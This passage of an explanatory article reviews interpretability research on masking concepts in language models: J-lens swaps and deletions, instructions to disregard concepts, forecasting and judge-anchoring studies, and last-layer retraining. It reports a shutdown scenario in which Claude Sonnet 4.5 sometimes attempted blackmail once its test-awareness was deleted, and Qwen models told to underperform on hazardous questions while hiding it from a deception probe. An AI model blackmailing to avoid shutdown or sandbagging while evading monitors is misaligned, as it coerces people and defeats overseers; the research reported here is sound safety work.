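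The main intervention swaps two concepts. To replace "Spanish" with "French", the researchers work out how much of the "Spanish" and "French" vectors the activation contains, then exchange the two amounts. They leave the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors unchanged. If the amounts were 5 and 1, the swap would subtract 4 times the "Spanish" vector and add 4 times the "French" one. The model then completes its computation from the edited activation.

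### Swapping Spanish for French

In the central experiment, the model read short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. It then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. For the last task, the researchers inserted a sentence in another language. With a Spanish passage and French as the replacement, the results were as follows:

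| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

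The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts in all these tasks. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared at similar rates for each kind of task. After the swap, answers that named the language or drew an inference from it followed the new language on essentially every trial. The swap hardly affected how the model continued the text or detected a change of language.

The last row is especially informative because the inserted sentence was in French. If the model had detected the sentence by comparing its language with the J-space's label for the surrounding text, swapping that label to "French" should have made the sentence seem to fit, but the model still answered "Yes".

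The edit changed all the other answers, so it was not simply too weak to affect continuation. A more serious limitation is that the researchers swapped the language at the question's tokens, while every Spanish word in the passage is also evidence of the language. If the swap did not cover the passage's tokens, attention could still bring in what they encoded, including any copy of "Spanish" in their J-space. The experiment would then show only that continuation does not depend on the copy at the question, and it might still depend on copies at the passage's tokens.

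### Counting characters in a line

A similar experiment used information that is not normally in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages broken into lines of roughly equal width. To continue a passage in the same format, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. They compared this task with asking the model for the line's length directly, and with asking for the first letter of that length written as a word.

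In one passage, the model continued the text and broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts. When asked for the length, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of the length written as a word, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it didn't have to output a number. The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties at every position. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line break stayed where it was.

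Across eleven passages, the count was almost absent from the J-space when the model was continuing the text, appeared when the model had to report it, and appeared most often when the model had to use it in a further step.

The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than the unchanged Spanish, because there was almost nothing in the J-space to swap. It is more informative that the count was missing even though the model was plainly using it. Similarly, when a passage called for an adjective next, the model supplied "unacceptable" without "adjective" appearing in the readouts. When the researchers asked the model for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

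Only the language experiment is a case of masking, since a masked representation has to be present. The character count shows instead that a question can bring a representation into the J-space that would otherwise be absent. An employer who asked a screening model to explain its scores might therefore find concepts in its J-space that were absent during scoring.

### Splitting a concept in two

The J-lens finds directions that make a model say particular words, so editing those directions should change what the model says. To test whether other directions could have the same effect, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens and split each into its J-space part and the rest.

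To test verbal report, the researchers made a vector for each concept. They recorded the model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of the concept vector, made from up to 16 J-lens vectors, carried a median of only 6 to 7% of its variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using one part of the concept vectors at a time and scaling the changes to the same size.

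They also tested questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, a model has to identify the spider before it can recall the number eight. Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For the split test, they built a probe for each unspoken concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracting the average for all the concepts.

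| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | About 10–15% |
| What counts as success | New item among the five likeliest answers | New answer is the likeliest |
| Success from swapping J-lens vectors directly | 88% | 60% |
| Success from swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success from swapping the rest | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

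The last row shows whether the rest had its effect through the J-space. Later layers might have used the rest to work out the new concept and then written that concept into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues blocked this route by holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, which removed most of the remaining effect. On two-step questions, for example, success fell from 28% to 6%.

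The two-step result is more persuasive because the researchers swapped a concept that never appears in the model's output. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as it should if the model identifies the animal first. If the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", so that swapping the animals changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

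These figures show a concept's representation being partly masked from a decision in a way an ordinary probe could easily miss. More than nine-tenths of the variance in the vectors for naming lay outside the J-space. A probe might well find the concept there, yet that portion had almost no effect on what the model named. Some of it may still support other tasks, and some may reflect how the researchers obtained the vectors, since an activation recorded after "Tell me about spiders" also encodes preparation for an answer about spiders.

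### Deleting the J-space

Swapping one concept at a time can't show how many tasks depend on the J-space as a whole, so Gurnee and colleagues removed most of its contents. At every token position in a band of layers, they deleted the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left in place the components for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, because deleting those might only stop the model from outputting an answer it had already reached. They ran light, medium and heavy versions, each on a different band of layers, and tested the model on fourteen tasks.

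| Effect of deletion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even in the heavy version | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Score fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller intact model | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
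| Score fell much less when the model wrote out its working | School mathematics problems, answered directly or with written working |

Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the heavy version. The researchers suggest that writing out the steps helps because a model can then read intermediate results from its own text instead of holding them in the J-space. This complicates masking, since a concept deleted from the activations could return through that text.

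Deletion changed next-token predictions on ordinary documents much less often than it changed answers to two-step questions. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The altered model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

The division between tasks is not exact. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, but deleting the J-space badly damaged performance on trivia questions. Scores on multiple-choice questions, which also test factual knowledge, barely changed. Choosing from a list may be less demanding than producing an answer unaided.

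The rule for sparing tokens may also explain some of the difference. In a sentiment test, "positive" and "negative" are probably both among the likeliest next tokens, so the deletion would leave in place the vectors the task depends on. In a two-step question, it would spare the final answer but delete the intermediate concept. The fourteen tasks are good evidence that some abilities depend on the J-space much more than others, but weaker evidence that the robust ones don't use it at all.

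### The same information in another form

When Claude continues a Spanish passage in Spanish, the language clearly affects its output. The experiments therefore show only that continuation is largely independent of one representation of the language.

Suppose a model's activation has a J-space part, u, and a remainder, r, both of which depend on the passage's language. As a rough simplification, suppose also that the model's answer when asked to name the language is a function of u alone, and its continuation is a function of r alone:

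answer = f(u), continuation = g(r)

Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes u but not r, so the model answers "French" but continues in Spanish. Replacing the whole passage with a French one changes both u and r, so the model answers "French" and continues in French. The answer and the continuation both depend on the language, but through different parts of the activation.

*J-Space*, an explanatory article on the results, similarly describes two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts. The J-space's copy of "Spanish" determines the answer when a question requires it, unlike the unused information in the counting network's final layers, which could not affect any output. The copy would therefore count as a representation even for philosophers who require that a representation be used.

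Scoring résumés could work like continuation. If replacing "woman" with "man" in a screener's J-space left the score unchanged, the score might still depend on gender through another part of the activation, as with the screener that stored gender twice. The swap would show only that the score doesn't use the representation of gender most readily available for verbal report.

Nobody knows in detail why a model would encode the same fact in more than one way. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers a plausible explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the fact that Jordan played basketball before it is clear whether the fact will be needed. Many later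 computations might use it, so it helps to store basketball in a standard direction that all of them can read. The shared direction is unnecessary if only one part of the network ever reads a concept, and only when one other part produces it.

Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the experiments, point to similar divisions in people. A visual illusion can change what someone reports seeing without necessarily changing how they move their hand. This helps explain why a report can be a poor guide to behaviour, but it isn't evidence about how Claude works.

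A single answer can also combine the two kinds of processing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space contained the intermediate results 21 and 42. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) the likeliest answer. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space. Masking a concept only in the J-space could therefore stop it from influencing one step of a decision while an earlier step still used it.

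### Masking a concept from one decision

The researchers found that Claude already used a J-space representation for some tasks and not others. This division came from ordinary training, and none of the experiments was designed to build a mask. But the same methods might also be used to build one. An engineer could delete a concept's J-lens vectors only while a model makes a particular decision, which would leave the weights unchanged and the concept available the rest of the time.

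The deletion would have to be limited in this way because many computations share the same J-space representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and swapped the representation of "France" for that of "China" in the same way each time. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Permanently deleting "France" would presumably interfere with all three computations.

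However, sharing was far from universal. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At the original strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. It tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

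In the relevant layers, the next MLP block also amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small set of attention heads specialises in copying J-space contents from one token to later ones, so an engineer who deleted a concept at the tokens of one decision would have to stop these heads from copying it back from earlier tokens.

The experiment that came closest to deliberately masking a representation from a consequential decision tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail. In a fictional scenario, the model worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers deleted the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation",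 the model identified the test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

Deleting the concept from the J-space therefore changed what the model did as well as how it described its situation, but it is less clear how. Nanda points out that the deletion makes the model less likely to write these words, and that what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. The change in behaviour may have come more from the words missing from its reasoning than from the concept missing inside the model. This complication would not arise in a hiring system that only outputs a score.

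Like erasure, masking can remove a concept that a safeguard depends on. In this case, the deleted concept had helped prevent blackmail, but the model still refused to blackmail in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds.

### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as an approximation to whatever shared representations the model uses. Its most obvious limitation is that each vector corresponds to a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so the lens could show it only as the fragment "black". Deleting the vector for that fragment might leave the concept largely intact.

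They tried to address this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that led up to the word, averaged the activations just before it would appear, and compared that average with the one for the other words. This gave usable vectors for longer names. In a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping Tchaikovsky's vector for Beethoven's changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The J-lens vectors for the first fragments of their names could not do this. However, the template lens sometimes picked up the eventual answer instead of the intermediate concepts.

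A failed swap is therefore ambiguous. For the number words whose swaps never redirected an answer, Claude might calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for those words might not match the directions it uses. The same doubt applies when swapping "woman" and "man" leaves a score unchanged. The language and line-length experiments reduce it by showing that the same vectors work on other questions, but a task could still use a related concept that has no single-token name.

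The lens also doesn't show how the concepts it lists fit together, so someone who saw "woman" and "manager" in the same readout couldn't tell whether the applicant or the employer was the woman. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. They also don't know whether the first third of the model has no J-space contents or whether the lens fails to read them.

Most importantly for masking, Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space. In their account, a model uses it when a task requires passing information to an operation specified by the context, and bypasses it for automatic processing. But they chose tasks for which that distinction seemed clear, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space. Under that definition, finding out whether scoring résumés is automatic requires testing whether it depends on the J-space. The answer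 could also vary with depth in the network. In one experiment, early J-space representations of a concept mattered for avoiding its name but not for saying it.

### Evidence from other models

Nanda and two junior colleagues tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They built the lens from 25 texts, which should have been enough, since Anthropic had found in its own tests that ten worked nearly as well as a thousand.

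Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported. Telling Qwen to hold a concept in mind had some success in bringing it into the J-space, and the layers fell into bands like Claude's, though less cleanly. Tests that had the model work across languages or read misspelled words also reproduced the original pattern, but tests using poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

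The results for two-step facts were harder to interpret. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is close to the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, swapping the country will also change the capital, even if the model never works out the country as a separate step. The evidence from Claude is stronger because swapping the intermediate concept took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answer.

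Nanda still finds the evidence for some kind of shared working memory overwhelming, but he is not convinced by all the details of its structure. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them. He also expects its errors to matter more when researchers edit activations than when they only read them. An edit made with an inaccurate vector removes only part of the intended concept and also disturbs something else. This is a particular concern for masking, which depends on accurate edits.

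The method may also work poorly on small models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the simpler logit lens did in all eleven layers tested, even when built from 150 texts instead of 30. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than Claude or Qwen, so it may have less of this structure to find.

Nanda's replication does not list the language or line-length tests among its experiments. It therefore supports something like a J-space in another model, but not the finding that matters most here, that one task can depend on a J-space representation while another does not use it. The direct evidence for that finding comes from Anthropic's nineteen passages. Others could repeat the test fairly easily, since *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for eight models. A stronger version would make the swap at every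 token of the passage as well as the question, and would check whether the model still continues in the original language.

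## Whether a model can be told to hold a concept without using it

A user can write one sentence telling a model to disregard a concept, whereas deleting the concept from the model's activations requires access to the model and a good estimate of the concept's direction. If such instructions worked, they would be by far the easiest way to mask a concept, and they would leave it available for every other decision.

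Models can hold a concept when asked to while they do an unrelated task. It is much less clear whether an instruction can stop a concept from affecting a decision to which it is relevant. In the best tests, instructions at most reduce the concept's influence.

### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models to copy out a sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote. In a second version, the instruction was not to think about the word. Lindsey made a vector for each word from "Tell me about" prompts, as Gurnee and colleagues later did, then compared it with the activation at each copied token. The measure was cosine similarity:

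cos(h, c) = (h·c) / (|h| |c|)

Here h is the activation, c is the concept vector, and the bars mean length. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if c = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the result is 0.6. Vectors for unrelated words served as a baseline.

Every model represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. The similarity tended to jump at particular tokens, with no obvious pattern. Most models stayed somewhat above baseline even when told not to think about the word.

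Promising a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening a punishment, had much the same effect as a direct instruction. But the difference between the positive and negative versions mostly disappeared when the prompt only contained a remark such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". So the models were responding to the instruction, not just to whether the word appeared in a positive or negative phrase.

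In Claude Opus 4.1, the concept's representation faded to baseline by the final layer. Lindsey calls this kind of representation "silent". In the older Claude 3 models, it stayed above baseline through the final layer, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word.

### What a silent concept can still do

The next token comes from the final layer's activation, so a concept that has faded by then does not directly raise the score of its own name. It can still affect the output through earlier layers, so the fading alone doesn't support Lindsey's conclusion that it has effectively no effect. When Claude works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the concept "spider" determines the answer without appearing in the output. A résumé screener could likewise use gender in its middle layers to adjust a score and retain no trace of gender in the final layer.

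The conclusion is probably right for copying anyway, because the sentence on the page determines nearly every token. But this also makes copying an easy test. Aquariums are irrelevant to what the model should write, whereas an employer wants to mask gender because it might affect the score.

A concept that has no effect when it first appears can still influence a later answer, since attention can retrieve it. Another of Lindsey's experiments illustrates this, although it added concepts directly to the activations instead of telling the model to hold them. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced its reply to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had added the word's vector to the activations on the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 was more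 likely to say it had meant it. Adding the vector only after the forced word had no similar effect.

A related test comes closer to masking. Lindsey added a word's vector while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence exactly. Across 50 pairs of words and sentences, every model did both far more often than chance, although none was perfect. The added concept could therefore determine the answer to one request without changing the answer to the other. Lindsey treats this as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is, because small changes to the prompt affected it greatly.

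### The same experiment on open models

In July 2026, other researchers repeated the copying experiment on 14 public-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights. In every model, the concept's representation rose above baseline when the model was told to think about the concept. When the model was told not to, the representation stayed near baseline but was often slightly above it. The size of the difference showed no clear trend with model size.

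The silent pattern was clearest in the two largest Qwen models and absent from the Tulu models. It also varied within Qwen3-14B, where "mirrors" faded by the final layer but "denim" did not.

Even when a concept was still strong at the last layer, the Qwen and Gemma models were very likely to copy the whole sentence correctly. The Tulu models were less accurate, mostly because they tended to begin with a quotation mark. At the final token, however, all the models often favoured a comma or something similar when told to think about a word, as though the sentence would continue. The researchers left this token out of their main accuracy figures. The instruction therefore had some effect on the output, but the concept itself did not appear in the text.

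Nobody has established how the instruction works. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may mark the tokens of the upcoming sentence as worth attending to, so that attention brings the concept into them. The result in very small models fits a simple mechanism of this kind better than an ability to monitor and control one's own thoughts. In the collection of responses by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda was surprised that such instructions work at all, and particularly that "think" and "don't think" have different effects. He had no good explanation of the mechanism.

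The July researchers also tested whether an instruction could suppress a concept that a model was using. They told two Qwen models to answer questions about hazardous knowledge wrongly and to hide that they were doing so, while a probe measured signs of deception in the activations. Then they added an instruction to suppress those signs. The probe's scores did not fall, and the models kept giving wrong answers. Qwen3-32B got 21% right with the extra instruction and 22% without it, compared with 74% when nobody told it to underperform. These models could not suppress a concept connected to what they were doing, even though they could activate an unused one on request.

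### Mentioning, forbidding and ignoring

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar copying test with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, and "orange" topped the list in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, so the model was doing the arithmetic even though the result never appeared in the text it wrote.

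They then compared four kinds of prompt, each with five to eight wordings:

| Prompt | How often the concept topped the list |
|---|---|
| Concentrate on the concept | On most trials |
| Mention the concept without any instruction | Almost as often |
| Do not think about the concept | About as often as a bare mention |
| The concept is irrelevant to this task | Well below a bare mention, but not zero |

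This pattern held for arithmetic and for fruit and other categories, but not for the harder task of counting the characters in a line. The concepts almost never appeared when they weren't mentioned. A concept had to reach the top at only one layer and one token to count, so the measure may hide differences in strength. The July researchers used cosine similarity instead and did not find that the "irrelevant" wording gave more control than "don't think".

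Telling a model that screens résumés to disregard gender puts the word "gender" in the prompt, and naming a concept is nearly enough to bring it into the J-space. Résumés usually contain cues to gender already, so this instruction may add little. But an instruction to disregard a concept that would otherwise have been absent could introduce it.

An instruction may also change the J-space without changing other representations of the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model code in JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They did the same with verb tenses, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples of each. The imagined property's name rose by several standard deviations in the lens. A probe for the property itself, which read only activity outside the J-space, moved by at most about one standard deviation. Text that actually had the property moved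 the probe by three to six standard deviations.

These instructions were to imagine something rather than disregard it, but the results suggest that an instruction to disregard gender could make the word "woman" less prominent in the J-space while leaving the model's other encodings of gender unchanged. If a score depended on those other encodings, the instruction would appear effective through the lens but would not change the score.

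Holding a concept can also interfere with other work, even when the concept is irrelevant. When the researchers asked for arithmetic alone, the correct answer appeared near the top of the lens on 95% of trials. When they asked for citrus fruits as well, this fell to 72%. The fruit and the calculated answer rarely appeared at the same token. Two simple concepts, such as fruit and farm animals, interfered with each other much less.

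### Forbidden words

People told not to think about a white bear tend to think about it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, then checked part of the result in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. All three models are small and fairly old. The experiments covered 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, and used 136 writing prompts, such as a request to describe an arctic environment. Each prompt had five versions, one with no added instruction and four with different instructions.

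| Added instruction | Semantic similarity of the text to the concept | Texts that used the word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Include a white bear | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| Do not mention a white bear | 0.284 | 0% |
| Do not mention a large white mammal living in the Arctic | 0.282 | 0% |
| Do not mention flowers | 0.299 | 12.3% |

Linear probes measured how strongly the activations encoded each concept. In Llama's last layer, at tokens associated with the concept, the average probe score was 0.26 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.85 when the prompt forbade it and 0.87 when the prompt asked for it. Forbidden concepts were thus nearly as decodable as requested ones. The results did not consistently show the effect seen in people, where forbidding a thought makes it more prominent than inviting it does.

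But the prompt's own words could explain most of this. A prompt that forbids white bears has to name them, and some of the probes read the tokens that name them, where the concept is easy to detect from the words alone. At layer 0, which holds the tokens' initial vectors before the model has processed them, the score was already 0.80 for both forbidden and requested concepts.

Ramnauth and Scassellati tried to rule this out by describing the concept without naming it, for example as a large white mammal. Llama's probe scores, averaged over layers, were 0.55 when the concept was described, 0.14 when it was absent and 0.77 when the prompt asked for it by name. The order was the same in the other two models. This rules out an explanation based on the exact word, but the description still introduces the concept. In Mistral, the gap between describing the concept and leaving it out was largest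 at layer 0, so related words such as "arctic" probably account for much of it.

The activation at the last token is more informative, because the model predicts its next word from it. Forbidding a concept raised the probe score there most in layer 3, by 0.28 over the version without the concept. This effect shrank in deeper layers, while a requested concept stayed prominent. The result resembles Lindsey's silent pattern, although the two experiments measured different things.

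### Whether the forbidden concept shaped the text

Ramnauth and Scassellati report that a forbidden concept influenced what models wrote even when the word for it did not appear. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. Texts written under such instructions were closer to the forbidden concept by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021) than matched texts whose prompts left the concept out. This difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and roughly a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept.

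The last row of the table weakens this evidence. Texts written under an unrelated prohibition, such as the one on flowers, were closer to the concept than texts written when the concept itself was forbidden. The gap was 0.0115, as large as the difference in the other direction. Adding any prohibition seems to have changed the writing, and forbidding this concept moved the text away from it compared with forbidding something else.

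Use of the word confounds both comparisons. The texts without a relevant prohibition sometimes used it, which would raise their similarity. The researchers also removed texts that used the word despite being forbidden to, leaving 375 of 408, so the reported rate of zero probably results at least partly from that exclusion.

They also found attention heads that gave more weight to the forbidden words than to requested ones, though average attention to the forbidden words was slightly lower. They call their evidence correlational because they never changed the concept's representation to see whether the text changed.

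### Avoiding a concept by using it

Gurnee and colleagues made such a change in an experiment about avoiding an answer. The model read a sentence that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower. It then had to name either the country the sentence was about or a different one. The researchers kept the 63 items on which the model did both reliably, naming the implied country with a probability of at least 85% when asked for it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it. Then they deleted the J-lens vector for the implied concept.

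Deleting France's vector late in the network, at 75 to 92% of the model's depth, made the model less likely to say "France" in answer to either question. Deleting it earlier, at 38 to 54%, barely affected naming but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name somewhere else. Deleting another country's vector caused only a small increase, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

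The early representation of France therefore helped the model avoid saying "France", probably by allowing later layers to suppress the word. Deleting the representation of a forbidden concept could make the concept more likely to appear in the text.

This also limits what any experiment on forbidden words can establish about masking. If a model must avoid naming the country a sentence implies, its answer has to depend on that country. It can't say "France" when the sentence implies France, but it could if the sentence implied Germany. A description of the Arctic that deliberately leaves out bears depends on the concept of bears in the same way.

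A model told to disregard gender is instead supposed to give a man and a woman the same score. In principle, it could do this without reading gender at all, or it might detect an applicant's gender and correct for its own bias, much as the linear screener with weights (1, −1) used one number to cancel the gender in another. In the second case, deleting gender from the part of the network that makes the correction would bring the bias back.

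### Forecasting events that have already happened

A test of whether a model can disregard information needs a decision that the information could change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used forecasting in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Researchers would like to test models' forecasts on past events, but the models have often read about the outcomes in training. One proposed remedy is to tell the models to use only what people knew before a certain date.

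Li and colleagues told nine models from 2024 and 2025 to answer 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments using only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which preceded every outcome. Of these questions, 201 were settled before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The other 276 were settled after all the training data ended. If the models could comply, they should forecast about equally well on both groups.

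The measure was the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars appear so often in training data.

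The second group might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions with outcomes in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but largely before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose outcomes came too late for either model's training data, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so greater skill doesn't explain its advantage on the earlier questions. This is good evidence that knowledge of the outcomes leaked into the forecasts, though the comparison covers only two models.

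Even the 48% may overstate how far the models disregarded the information they had. Suppose a model has information that one event happened and another did not, and forecasts them at 95% and 5%. After the instruction, it forecasts 65% and 35%. Its Brier score rises from 0.0025 to 0.1225, about 48% of the way to 0.25. Yet anyone could still tell from the forecasts which event happened. A model can therefore close much of the gap by becoming less confident, while still using the information.

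Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. Models trained for reasoning wrote explanations free of later information 98.8% of the time, but their gap was larger than other models' (0.097 compared with 0.067). An employer would have similarly weak grounds for thinking that gender played no part in a screener's decision because the screener's explanation didn't mention it.

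### Disregarding a score in the prompt

Knowledge from training may be especially hard to set aside, because the model cannot tell exactly when it learned each fact. Courts face a simpler version of this problem when a judge tells jurors to disregard a particular piece of evidence. The closest equivalent for language models is *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that grade other models' work.

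Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt also described the text as a revision, gave the attempt number and reported a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text's quality. Across about 185,000 valid gradings, seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included these details, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points.

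The models were not told that the earlier score was random, and a sensible grader might give some weight to a colleague's opinion. The more relevant test added a warning to disregard the earlier material. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this on one combination of model and grading task, and the warning did not reduce the total effect. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help either.

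They also tested a classification task from industry with correct labels supplied by people. Showing the model a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made and changed 10% of its correct answers to the wrong label. Here the warning did improve the effect on accuracy, so such instructions may help in some tasks and not others, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring.

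None of these behavioural tests examined the models' activations, so they cannot show whether a model kept using the same representation or drew on another copy when a warning failed. They also cannot show whether a warning that worked left the information in the network, as masking requires, or stopped the model from encoding it. An experimenter could find out by giving a grader the same text with different earlier scores, adding the warning, and checking whether a probe can still recover the score and whether swapping the score's representation changes the grade.

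A company can leave an earlier score out of the prompt, but it cannot withhold facts that the model learned in training, or an applicant's gender when the rest of the résumé reveals it.

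## Whether training can stop reliance and leave the information in place

An instruction leaves a model's weights unchanged, but training can change how the readout uses a concept. If a résumé screener had a linear readout, training would only need to make the readout's weights orthogonal to the concept direction for gender, and the layers that encode gender could stay the same. People who build image classifiers have long tried to do something similar, because the classifiers often rely on cues that are only correlated with the right answer.

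### Replacing the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of birds and landscapes. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird (water for waterbirds, land for landbirds), so a network can do well in training by relying mostly on the background.

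They trained a network in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer and fitted a new linear layer to the activations beneath it. They fitted the new layer using a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common, so the background no longer predicted the answer. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for whichever combination the network handles worst, and it rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a network stops relying on a cue that usually works.

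Ordinary training had already taught the network to encode the birds, so a new last layer was enough. A network trained without any mismatched images had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.4%, but it reached 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues put the birds on a plain grey background.

Training the whole network to avoid the background may achieve little more than retraining its last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with a method that trains every layer to do well on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with the second method. Once both networks had a new last layer, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%, so the second method's advantage had come almost entirely from how the last layer weighted the features. These figures show how well each network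 encoded the birds, but not how much it still encoded about the backgrounds.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always stop a network from relying on a feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that the retrained models could still rely on misleading cues. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to try to make a network classify objects by shape instead of texture. When the two conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. For a network trained from the start on images without the usual textures, the share was 81.4%.

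These experiments are limited as evidence about masking because they freeze the encoder (the part of the network up to the chosen layer), which guarantees that the background remains in the activations. A harder test lets the encoder change too, since training could then remove the concept, move it or disguise it.

### Penalising sensitivity to a concept

Last-layer retraining also needs examples that break the misleading pattern, and it never mentions the concept directly. An alternative is to identify the concept direction and penalise the network whenever its output responds to it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, added this penalty to the usual measure of error:

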